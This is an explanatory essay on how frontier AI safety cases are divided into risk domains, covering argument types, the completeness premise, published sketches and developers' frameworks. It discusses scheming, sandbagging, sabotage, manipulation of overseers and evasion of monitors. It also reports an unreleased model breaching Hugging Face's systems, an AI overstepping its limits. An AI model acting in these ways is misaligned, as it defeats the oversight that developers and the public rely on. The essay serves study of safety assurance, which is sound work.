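# How frontier AI safety arguments are divided by threat domain

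## What safety cases and risk domains are

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways. Since 2024, researchers and AI companies have been adapting the method to frontier AI, the general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their day. Developers make separate safety arguments about biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, the model's own autonomy or misalignment (its pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend), and the automation of AI research. Each of these is a risk domain, a class of severe harm with its own threshold, tests and conclusion.

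### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In an invented and much simplified example from aviation, a manufacturer's objective is to show that a bird strike will not bring down its new twin-propeller aircraft. The scope is the aircraft as built, on the routes and at the speeds that the airline has planned. The manufacturer breaks the objective into two smaller claims, that a propeller keeps working after it hits a bird and that the crew can land on the other engine if it stops. For evidence, engineers fire birds at a spinning propeller and pilots land with one engine off. The argument is the reasoning that connects the test results to the claims, such as that the test birds weighed as much as the birds on the planned routes. If the airline then opens a route across a wetland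 full of geese, the safety case fails even though the test results are still correct, because the geese are heavier than the test birds.

A challenge like the geese is called a defeater. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) want developers to write defeaters into the safety case so that reviewers can see how it might fail. They describe safety cases in terms of claims, arguments and evidence, with the objective as the top claim.

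A safety case includes an argument, which a file of test results lacks. Buhl and colleagues insist that the argument's conclusion be about an outcome, namely that the system is safe enough. Proof that the design follows a standard, or that the testers used the best available methods, does not establish this by itself. The developer also bears the burden of proof, so the reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

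It is unsettled how much risk a safety case should accept. In their sketch of a safety case for a frontier model, Buhl and colleagues set the limit at a yearly probability of one in ten million for an event that kills 1,000 people or more. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) suggest 0.1% over the period of deployment for a catastrophe on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Both figures are only illustrations, but for a deployment of about a year they differ by a factor of about ten thousand. Goemans and colleagues decline to give a number because nobody can yet reliably connect test results to a probability of disaster.

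Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced them in 1965. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s weakened confidence in the older approach, in which companies followed fixed design rules without having to think through the safety of the whole system, and safety cases spread to petrochemicals, rail, defence and aerospace. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do. The inquiry into the loss of an RAF Nimrod, a British military aircraft, in Afghanistan in 2006 criticised them. In August 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), announced research on safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed at the time. By November 2026 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new internal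 processes.

### Why a general-purpose model is hard for the method

Safety engineers start by fixing the boundary of the system and listing its hazards, the potential sources of harm. They can do this for a reactor because it stands on one site, does one job, and has well-known hazards, such as a release of radioactive material. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* that established practice relies on well-specified boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, and that generative AI has none of these. A model's abilities emerge unpredictably from training, its behaviour varies with the wording of a request, and its risks shift when somebody trains it further or wraps it in new software (called scaffolding).

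The scope of the argument therefore becomes very wide. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues covers a system open to anyone with a free online account. The system also changes after release, so the developer shows that the model would stay safe even after a year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding, plus a stated amount of further training. Once the gains exceed this buffer, the developer must write a new safety case.

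Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), writing from the tradition of safety engineering in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, find it unclear which events belong on the list of hazards for a frontier model, or who should decide. They ask, for example, whether a model whose developers specified its goal wrongly is a hazard from the start, or only once the damage could reach billions of dollars. Counting only catastrophes, as Clymer and colleagues do, makes the list manageable but leaves out harms like sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, which can do psychological damage without causing a disaster.

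Goemans and colleagues judged in 2024 that a complete safety case, covering every risk over a frontier model's whole lifecycle, was not feasible. They proposed writing the parts separately, as building blocks.

### Cutting by argument and cutting by harm

One way to divide a safety case is by type of argument. Clymer and colleagues distinguish four types, which they illustrate with reasons to believe that a robber will not steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant who cannot steal it (inability), may be in jail (control), or may be someone who does not steal (trustworthiness). Or the head of the security service, whom one has reason to believe, may say that the diamond is secure (deference).

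In an inability argument, a red team, people whose job is to think like attackers, first lists ways in which users or the model itself could cause the harm. It then designs proxy tasks, which are safe tests that stand in for steps of the real attack, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the attack. The next step is elicitation, which means trying to get the model's best performance, for instance by training it on human demonstrations. If the model still fails, and nothing that happens during deployment will change that, the argument holds. Its weakness is that the red team will never think of everything, so Clymer and colleagues want a margin of safety, meaning that the model should also fail at easier versions of the tasks.

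A control argument concedes more. The model may be able to cause the harm, but restrictions around it stop that from happening. When the restrictions exist to stop people from misusing a capable model, the usual short name is a safeguards argument. Control arguments can carry numbers. Suppose that an AI system keeps trying to cause a catastrophe and that the developer withdraws all its systems at the first attempt it catches. If each attempt succeeds with probability P(succeeds) and the developer catches it with probability P(caught), the chance that a success comes before a catch is

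P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)].

If one attempt in a hundred works and the monitors catch 49, the chance that the AI system succeeds before it is caught is 1/50, or 2%. To get the overall risk, the developer multiplies this by the probability that any competent attempt happens at all. The formula treats attempts as independent, but an AI system that fails unnoticed may learn how the controls work. Clymer and colleagues suggest giving the model a generous number of failed practice attempts before measuring its success rate.

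A trustworthiness argument is that the model could cause the harm but reliably will not. This is hard to show because deployment differs from testing. Millions of users may search harder than the testers did for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. A model might also behave well in tests because it is waiting for a better opportunity to cause harm. Deference arguments rely on the judgement of a trusted AI adviser, and in 2024 Clymer and colleagues thought existing systems were far from good enough for that role.

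They expected developers to move through these types in order as models grew stronger. Inability arguments rest on tests of dangerous capabilities, which they rated as already practical and potentially very strong evidence. They rated these tests as weak in scalability, however, because a model that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* adds that confidence in an inability argument should fall well before a model reaches the threshold for dangerous capability, because small errors in the tests or the threshold start to matter as the model approaches it.

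The other way to divide a safety case is by type of harm, which produces the risk domains. Goemans and colleagues place one claim for each domain under the overall objective, alongside a claim that the division is adequate. For that claim to be true, the developer must have found every major domain, and the total risk must be acceptable, as well as the risk in each domain. If each of four domains carried a risk exactly at Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit of one in ten million a year, the model's total risk could be up to four times that limit.

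The two cuts cross. The entries in this grid are illustrations of what a developer would have to defend.

| Domain | Inability | Control | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | The model helps a novice no more than the internet does | Filters block the dangerous answers | The model refuses, however the user phrases the request |
| Cyberattack | The model cannot find and exploit serious flaws | Only vetted defenders can use the full capability | The model attacks no system without permission |
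| Autonomy or misalignment | The model cannot escape or evade oversight | Sandboxes and monitors stop the attempt | The model would not try |
| AI research automation | The model cannot do the work of research staff | People check its work before it shapes the next model | The model does the research without sabotaging it |

Deference would use the same argument in every risk domain, that a credible AI adviser vouches for the model. Each domain needs at least one argument that holds, or the model has no safety case, however strong the arguments in the other domains are. Arguments in different domains also depend on one another. AISI notes that a developer who relies on safeguards against misuse must still argue that the model could not cause harm intentionally. Filters against weapons requests do little if the model itself is able and inclined to defeat them.

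Developers often combine columns. While OpenAI trains a model, it relies mostly on sandboxes (closed computing environments) and monitoring, because it is least sure of the model's alignment then. It gives alignment more weight as more people get access. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that it should not depend on sandboxing alone.

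### Domain, threat model and capability threshold

People who write about AI risk often conflate domains, threat models and uplift. Cyberattack is a domain, covering everything from petty fraud to sabotage of a power grid. A threat model is one specific account of how harm comes about. Goemans and colleagues, who call it a risk model, build theirs from an attacker, a method and a target. In their example, a person without technical expertise uses an AI model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice would. Uplift is what the AI model adds compared with the other tools the person has. One domain contains many threat models, and another in cyberattack would be a spy agency stealing industrial secrets.

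A capability threshold describes an ability. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is at the Critical level for cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that its model Astra was the first to meet that description. The description doesn't specify an attacker or a target. OpenAI uses it to decide when to add safeguards, but the non-expert who wants to attack a water company might need far less help than the Critical level implies. A developer therefore has to show that its thresholds cover the threat models it worries about, including those that require less capability.

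Threat models also differ in whether people or AI systems intend the harm. In one example from Clymer and colleagues, terrorists ask a chatbot for instructions to make a bioweapon, and the proxy task is a set of questions about weapon development. In another, AI systems earn money and copy themselves across the internet until they control substantial resources, and the proxy task is to set up an account on an online marketplace for small jobs. The two kinds of threat require different evidence. For human misuse, the developer estimates how skilled, rich and determined the attackers are. When the threat comes from the model itself, the model might fail the test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Training the model on demonstrations of the task is a partial check, since hiding an ability may be harder under training, though very advanced models might resist even that.

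Some harm has both causes, as when an AI system works with criminals on its own initiative. The Hugging Face breach is similarly hard to classify because it was a cyberattack carried out by a model.

### Which documents carry the arguments

Sketches and templates are research papers that describe what a safety case for some domain would need to contain, usually for a hypothetical model. They do not judge whether a real model is safe. AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published one for cyberattack in November 2024 as a proof of concept.

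A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. The testing organisation METR introduced the idea in 2023 and later counted twelve examples in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. One of them, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has three "Tracked Categories" of capability. A framework covers all of a company's frontier models, while a safety case covers one system. Buhl and colleagues argue that a safety case must show that the developer followed its framework and also justify the framework itself, by explaining why a model below the thresholds is safe enough to release. Companies also write separate documents for legal compliance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), for example, explains how its practices match requirements in California and the European Union.

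Developers' safety conclusions about specific models mostly appear in system cards. A system card accompanies a single model release and gives test results and safety conclusions for each domain. Anthropic has added a periodic Risk Report, which is organised by threat model and covers the risk from all its models together. According to the news article *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*, one is due every three to six months under version 3.0 of the company's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads flexibility as that version's design principle, which would make the reports more important and the policy's wording less so. Anthropic had earlier promised reports on a single threat, sabotage by the model itself, for every future frontier model clearly more capable than its Claude Opus 4.5, and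 it published one for Claude Opus 4.6.

Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers mostly argue for safety at release, whereas a safety case should begin with the design and continue until the system is retired. An aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, they write, and a test flight without a crash is only one piece of the evidence. OpenAI's process of November 2026 partly meets this standard, because a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees and another before it goes to the public.

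## How published safety case sketches divide the argument

The cyber template by Goemans and colleagues shows the division most clearly because it sets out the top of the whole argument tree before developing one branch. The top-level objective (O) is that the AI system poses no unacceptable risk. An argument node below it (A0) splits the objective into a separate safety case for each risk domain, with domain claims labelled C1.1 to C1.N. C1.1 is the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer deploys it. The other example domains are loss of control, meaning that people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but the list is open-ended. C1.X is the claim that this division is adequate.

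In this notation, an argument is a step that replaces one claim with others. A0 is a decomposition, which breaks a broad claim into parts. The template's other kind of step is substitution, which replaces a claim about the world with a claim about a test, so that "the model is bad at finding software flaws" becomes "the model failed a set of flaw-finding exercises". Each step needs a side-claim to justify it. A substitution needs the claim that the exercises resemble real work, and a decomposition needs the claim that the parts together cover the broad claim.

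The template develops only C1.1, the cyber claim, in a tree that runs from the claim through particular kinds of attack to test results. It marks O, A0 and the other domain claims as out of scope, and includes them to show where the cyber argument would fit.

### The premise that the list is complete

Write S₁ for the claim that the risk in the first domain is acceptable, S₂ for the second, and so on to Sₙ. Write T for the top claim, that the system's total risk is acceptable. Somebody who reads a developer's domain conclusions one after another may be tempted to infer

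S₁ ∧ S₂ ∧ … ∧ Sₙ ⇒ T

where ∧ means "and". This inference is invalid. The valid one needs two more premises:

S₁ ∧ S₂ ∧ … ∧ Sₙ ∧ C ∧ A ⇒ T

C is the premise of completeness, that no unacceptable risk lies outside the listed domains. A is the premise that risks acceptable individually are also acceptable together. C1.X in the template combines the two premises.

A numerical example shows how the argument fails when C is false. Let r₁ to rₙ be the yearly probabilities of catastrophe in the listed domains, and r₀ the yearly probability of catastrophe from anything else. The total probability is at least the largest of these and at most their sum. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative limit of one in ten million a year. If four domains each carry a risk of one in a hundred million, their combined risk is at most four in a hundred million, which is within the limit. But if r₀ is one in a million,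 the total is at least ten times the limit, even though all four domain claims and the test results behind them are still true.

Testing can reveal that a claim about a listed domain is false, but it can't reveal a false completeness premise, because nobody wrote a test for the missing domain. An aircraft manufacturer that listed bird strikes and engine failure as hazards, and had excellent evidence on both, would learn nothing from that evidence about a fire in the cargo hold.

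The Hugging Face breach shows how two branches of a safety case can each look reasonable and still leave an incident uncovered. Every threat model in the cyber template has a human attacker. Goemans and colleagues left attacks by AI systems acting on their own to later research because they considered such abilities speculative in 2024. Their template also supports only the decision to deploy a model, and the model in the breach was unreleased. A developer that copied only the cyber branch would have had no claim covering the incident. The loss-of-control branch might have covered it, but the template leaves that branch empty.

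Developers can deal with C in several ways, each with a drawback. One is to argue for it. Goemans and colleagues expect developers to rely on assessments by third parties, including governments, and on two established hazard analysis methods. Failure Modes and Effects Analysis examines how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) maps who or what controls each process and identifies which control actions would be dangerous if taken or not taken. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues has a place for the same evidence in a risk identification report that sets out the method, a taxonomy of risks and an outside check.

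A developer can also weaken T by restricting the objective to a few key risk domains, as Buhl and colleagues suggest early safety cases could do. The inference then no longer needs C, but the conclusion becomes "acceptably safe as regards cyberattack and biological weapons", and a reader who remembers only "acceptably safe" will be misled.

A developer can also add a final domain called "everything else", which makes the list complete by definition. The cyber template does this within its own domain by dividing cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones, so every attack is one or the other. But the novel category includes every attack that nobody has thought of. The plan for these is to watch for them after release and respond, although according to the template, harm could come faster than the response.

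The cyber template recommends testing the easiest harmful attacks, because a model that cannot manage those is unlikely to manage harder ones. This shortcut is partial even within a domain, and it does not carry over to others. Failure at beginner-level hacking, for example, is little evidence about a model's grasp of virology.

Goemans and colleagues call uncertainty about completeness "perhaps the core challenge" for frontier AI safety cases. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 0% for identifying unknown risks, because it found no procedure for discovering new risk domains or threat models before deploying a model. The score measures what the framework commits OpenAI to do. OpenAI's staff may well look for new risks anyway, but an outsider can't cite an unpublished search as evidence for C.

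### Which domains have a worked sketch

Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (2025), distinguish sketches, which are written for a particular system, from templates, which a developer can fill in for its own system. They list even the wording of the top-level claim as an open problem.

Most of the published sketches concern loss of control. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), by Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, deals with AI agents that covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. Its evidence comes from tests of whether a model can scheme, cause harm or get round safeguards. Google's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025) makes an inability argument about the same threat. Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024) is about sabotage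 by a model. ASL-4, or AI Safety Level 4, is a tier of safeguards in the company's framework. The sketches use interpretability research (the study of a model's internal workings), controls on the model, and analysis of the incentives its training gave it.

Other sketches concern a model used inside the company that built it. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), by Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, considers a model that tries to leak sensitive data. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) considers one that manipulates employees. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at AISI, argues that training can make a model trustworthy. In debate, AI systems point out flaws in one another's answers so that people can judge work they could not check unaided.

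*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, assumes a capable model and argues that safeguards keep people from misusing it. The argument types in the table follow Clymer and colleagues' 2024 scheme. The last column gives the assumption each argument depends on most, which is often not the one its paper discusses most.

| Sketch | Date | Domain | Argument type | What it assumes |
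|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buhl and colleagues | October 2024 | Any catastrophe that dangerous capabilities make possible | Inability | The chosen limits on capability cover every route to catastrophe |
| Goemans and colleagues | November 2024 | Cyberattack | Inability | Somebody else argues the other domains and C1.X |
| Balesni and colleagues | November 2024 | Loss of control: scheming | Inability, control | Tests reveal what a model can do even if it wants to hide it |
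| Anthropic's ASL-4 sketches | 2024 | Loss of control: sabotage | Control, trustworthiness | Researchers can infer motives from a model's internals or training |
| Korbak and colleagues | January 2025 | Loss of control: theft of data by a model inside the company | Control | The red team attacks as well as the model could |
| Buhl, Pfau and colleagues | May 2025 | Loss of control: misalignment | Trustworthiness | Training by debate makes a model honest |
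| Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues | May 2025 | Human misuse | Safeguards | Experts and red teams foresee what real attackers would do |
| Google's stealth tests | 2025 | Loss of control: scheming | Inability | A model that fails the proxy tasks would fail at scheming |
| *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* | 2025 | Loss of control: manipulation of staff | Inability, control, trustworthiness | Tests can measure how far a model sways the people overseeing it |
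| Feakins and colleagues | 2026 | CBRN weapons and deceptive alignment | Controls from training to monitoring after release | Two hazards can stand in for many |

Six of the ten sketches deal only with loss of control, and one deals only with cyberattack. No sketch covers biological or chemical weapons on the scale of the cyber template. They come up in the 2026 example by Feakins and colleagues, and the misuse-safeguards example gives the type of argument a developer of a capable model would need. No sketch in the table treats automated AI research as a harm in its own right, although a sabotage argument for a model inside an AI company partly addresses it.

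There is little evidence that any of these arguments would persuade an outsider. Feakins and colleagues report that none of the work of this kind they cite had been formally peer reviewed, which they attribute to how fast the field moves.

In August 2024, AISI explained why it was concentrating on loss of control and autonomy. It said that existing models lacked the abilities needed for severe risks such as irreversible loss of human control, so capability tests were enough to argue that they did not pose those risks. Much more capable models might need other kinds of argument, which nobody knew how to write. Practice on weaker models would help but would not be sufficient, because many details would differ. AISI therefore wanted to start sketching safety cases well before full ones were possible, to find out which research was missing. Its partners included Redwood Research, for AI control,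 and Apollo Research, for interpretability-based evaluations. Both later published loss-of-control sketches that appear in the table.

Researchers wrote the most sketches for domains where they thought arguments were missing, rather than those where danger was closest. That made sense in 2024, and AISI expected the inability template to work well in areas other than cyber. But the only sketch devoted to cyberattack argues that the model lacks the ability. That argument now fails for a model like Astra, which has met OpenAI's Critical description. Its developer would have to adapt the general misuse example into a cyber safeguards argument.

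Few new sketches have appeared since 2025. In April 2026, AISI's safety case page listed three posts, the latest from February 2025. The newest work on loss of control develops measurements instead of safety cases. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) divides the risk into a misaligned motive, the capability to do harm, and evasion of monitoring, and breaks these down into 13 measurable aspects. The three parts correspond closely to the trustworthiness, inability and control arguments. According to the paper, earlier work mostly measured isolated failures and left it unclear how to combine the warning signs into one estimate, which is the same issue as premise A but within a single domain.

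### The objection from safety engineering

Safety engineers start by analyzing the system to identify the harms it could cause. They then assess and control each risk, decide how much remaining risk to accept, and report this work in the safety case. Feakins and colleagues argue that the frontier AI sketches instead start with a catastrophe the field already worries about, such as a scheming model or a bioweapon, and then give reasons to believe that the model will not cause it.

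The CBRN example shows what the usual order adds. It starts with the source of the hazard, which is material about CBRN weapons in the model's training data. Developers cannot remove all of it because there is too much data, so they use human ratings of the model's answers to train it to refuse harmful requests. That training is imperfect, so they add deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it replies. A named person has to accept the remaining risk. The same person must decide whether to accept a side effect of the human ratings, which can make a model more sycophantic.

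The domain structure is weakest at handling this side effect. In a CBRN safety case, the extra training would count as a success, and there would be no reason to mention sycophancy. Sycophancy would be listed in a hazard log, the running record that safety engineers keep of hazards and what has been done about them.

Feakins and colleagues also dispute the reason for using safety cases in AI. Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues both support the method by pointing to its use in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. But if developers take the name and the diagrams and leave out those industries' techniques, such as hazard analysis, the record of those industries is no evidence of whether the AI version will work. The critics warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made.

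They also object to some details. In the cyber template, evidence directly supports the claim about novel attacks, without an argument explaining why the evidence is enough. This omission matters because the claim is the catch-all branch, which has to cover every cyberattack the authors did not foresee. In most other places, it would be a small point of notation.

The sketches are not meant to be finished safety cases. Goemans and colleagues call theirs a proof of concept, and Buhl and colleagues say theirs only illustrates what a safety case might look like and might not be sound even for near-term systems. AISI adds that a full safety case for an existing model would include arguments the cyber template omits, such as that the organisation has a good safety culture and its staff have the right training. Buhl and colleagues also want developers to start the safety case when they plan a training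 run and keep updating it after release, which is close to what the engineers ask for.

That answers the criticism that the sketches are incomplete, but it doesn't fully answer the criticism that they list the threats before analysing the hazards. The cyber template uses hazard analysis as evidence for C1.X, to support a list that somebody has already drawn up, whereas a safety engineer would use the analysis to produce the list. This matters because a developer that already has tests, staff and thresholds for three domains has reason to conclude that three is the right number. But Buhl and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario for a model that the public can use for anything, so a developer has to start from some list, and severe harms are a defensible place to start.

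The critics have not shown how to do better at this scale. The top-level goal in their worked example is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Under it they place two hazardous events, which they say are two of many: CBRN capabilities and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while hiding different ones. Below that level, the example improves on the earlier sketches by giving each hazard separate arguments for development, deployment and the period after release, but it has the same gap at the level of A0. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), which Habli also co-wrote, starts from the whole system. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded, and the approach covers both narrow and general-purpose AI systems, with safety work in proportion to the risk in each setting.

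Researchers have begun to try hazard analysis on frontier AI. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) cites a systematic STPA study of frontier AI from June 2025 and another, from February 2026, on the factors that lead to loss of control. *Engineering a Safer World*, by a writer who modelled loss-of-control risk at AISI in 2024, recommends systems thinking partly because "loss of control" is so hard to define. This work could make the loss-of-control branch much more precise, but a better analysis of one branch cannot by itself show that the list of branches is complete.

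*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that many company frameworks concentrate on what a model can do, in areas such as CBRN and AI research, and on tendencies such as sandbagging. This focus can obscure risks that arise from how a company configures a model, who gets access to it, and which other systems it connects to. One technique the paper describes is hazard identification (HAZID), a structured brainstorming session that engineers hold early in a project to list hazards, the events that might trigger them, and the controls already in place.

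## Why developers chose these domains

Developers settled on their domains before they published reasons for them. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Holden Karnofsky found that none of the safety frameworks companies had released between late 2023 and mid-2024 came with an explanation of how the company chose its thresholds. He did not blame the companies, since thorough research on every threshold could have taken years while models kept improving. In a later essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he recalled hoping that such policies would increase efforts to tie capabilities to threat models.

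### The lists of 2023

Three documents from 2023 contain most of what went into the frameworks. In May, Toby Shevlane and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which names nine dangerous capabilities that developers should test for. In July, seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House, one of which was to test their own models for certain dangers. In October, President Biden signed an executive order that defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by the serious dangers it could create, and gave three examples of those dangers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

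In December, OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, with four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy.

| Danger | Shevlane and colleagues, May | White House commitments, July | Executive order, October | OpenAI, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Yes, as part of weapons in general | Biological, chemical, radiological | CBRN | CBRN |
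| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Deceiving human overseers | Yes | No | Yes | Tested under persuasion |
| Self-replication | Yes | Yes | No | Under model autonomy |
| Automated AI research | Yes | No | No | Under model autonomy |
| Long-range planning, political strategy, situational awareness | Yes | No | No | No category |
| Tool use and control of physical systems | No | Yes | No | No category |
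| Bias and discrimination | No | Yes | No | Handled outside the framework |

Only weapons and cyberattack appear in every column. Automated AI research and persuasion come from the researchers and OpenAI and are on neither government list.

The companies did not draw up their lists independently. OpenAI described its framework as one way of meeting the July commitments. Anthropic, which published its policy in September 2023, takes some credit for the broadly similar frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted within months. In 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that Meta's framework had helped shape its own criteria. The companies' agreement is therefore weaker evidence that they found the right domains.

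OpenAI did state its aim in 2023, which was to find the smallest set of "tripwires" that would cover any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. Watching the four capabilities is enough if every such catastrophe requires at least one of them. This is the completeness premise again, limited to what OpenAI's staff could imagine. OpenAI conceded that the list was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns".

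It also gave practical reasons for dividing risk into categories:

- Testers may get more out of a model by training it further or tailoring prompts for one field, so a worst-case test has to be specific to that field.
- Specialists in each field can build their own tests and monitoring.
- A problem in one field can get a narrow remedy. If a model becomes dangerous in biology, for instance, the company can block certain biology answers without restricting everything else.

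OpenAI's commitments took effect when any single category became more dangerous, because abilities in different fields may improve at different rates. This explains why a developer would want separate domains, but the same reasoning would support almost any division, including one that listed fraud or financial markets.

### OpenAI's five tests

In April 2025 OpenAI revised the list and published criteria for it. A capability becomes a Tracked Category, with thresholds and required safeguards, only if its risk meets all five criteria in the table. OpenAI announced its decision on each of the three cases but didn't publish an assessment against each criterion, so most of the results below are inferences from the reasons it gave.

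| Test | Requirement | Biological weapons | Persuasion | Nuclear or radiological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Somebody can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm | Pass | Pass, on OpenAI's 2023 account | Doubtful, given the physical barriers |
| Measurable | Tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for harm | Pass | Partial pass | Fail outside classified settings |
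| Severe | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Net new | Nobody could do it at that scale, at that cost or with those skills using the tools of 2021 | Pass | Arguable, because cost counts | Unclear |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can prevent it | Pass | Probable fail | Pass |

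**Biological weapons** fit the criteria closely. A model meets OpenAI's High threshold if it gives novices meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools of 2021 did, so the threshold includes the "net new" test. OpenAI estimates that a new agent as dangerous as the worst known pathogens could kill millions of people. It measures a model's capability by testing whether the model can supply critical information at five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release. Chemical weapons are in the same category largely because of their association with biological ones. OpenAI considers them less severe, gives biological tests priority and uses the results as indicators for both.

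**Persuasion** was a full category in OpenAI's 2023 rules. OpenAI set the High level at the persuasive power of a "country-wide change agent" and the Critical level at content that could get almost anyone to act against their natural interest, which it called a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states. By April 2025 its recent models had reached Medium, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*. Medium meant roughly as persuasive as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper. The rules barred OpenAI from deploying any model still above Medium with safeguards in place, so reaching High could have blocked a release.

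OpenAI said it dropped persuasion because the framework covers only risks that meet its definition of severe harm. It added that many of the problems need solutions at the level of society. It said it would handle the rest through its usage rules, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating influence operations. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that the framework was meant for catastrophic risks and was only part of the company's safety work. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, described the change as OpenAI no longer treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, complained that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas.

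The structure of the framework also suggests that persuasion failed the severity test. OpenAI has a second list for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but fail one of the other tests, and persuasion is not on that list either. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 description, because using a model to control a nation-state could easily cause more than hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI could reply that no such model is expected, and that realistic misuse, such as cheaper propaganda and better scams, does diffuse damage that people have time to counter. That is reasonable, but OpenAI did not argue it when it announced the change.

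The remark about society is a weaker reason, because OpenAI also plans to contribute to policy on pandemic preparedness and cyberdefence as models become dangerous in those areas, yet it kept both as tracked domains.

**Nuclear and radiological weapons** easily pass the severity test, but OpenAI stopped tracking them because it could not study them properly. Basic information about weapon design is public, but the expertise needed to build a working nuclear weapon is classified, so nobody outside a classified setting can fully assess how much a model would help someone build one. Building one also requires fissile material and specialised equipment. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests in this area and tests whether they do. It promised to work with US national security officials on how to assess the risk.

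### What a research category is

OpenAI's second list, Research Categories, includes nuclear and radiological weapons because the threat needs more study before anyone can measure it rigorously. Other entries, such as sandbagging, may do no direct harm but could undermine the safeguards on a tracked domain. If a model fails a biology test on purpose, for example, the result is invalid. OpenAI also moved self-replication and deception to this list. It had tested deception under persuasion in 2023 and now includes it in a category called Undermining Safeguards.

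For each research category, OpenAI commits to developing threat models, working on better tests and publishing summaries of its findings where feasible. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders who review safety decisions, receives the results. Research categories have no High or Critical level, so an alarming result does not automatically stop a release. Such a result may lead OpenAI to strengthen safeguards elsewhere or to start tracking the capability.

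These rules may change, since Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI was still using the framework's levels on 5 November, when it rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, as Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

### How Google and Anthropic choose

According to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google first identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm. For each path, it then works out the smallest set of capabilities a model would need and uses that set as a threshold, called a Critical Capability Level. For example, one path might be that an amateur grows and releases a known pathogen. If amateurs mostly get stuck when an experiment fails, the set would include the ability to coach someone through failed experiments, but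 not knowledge of the history of biological warfare.

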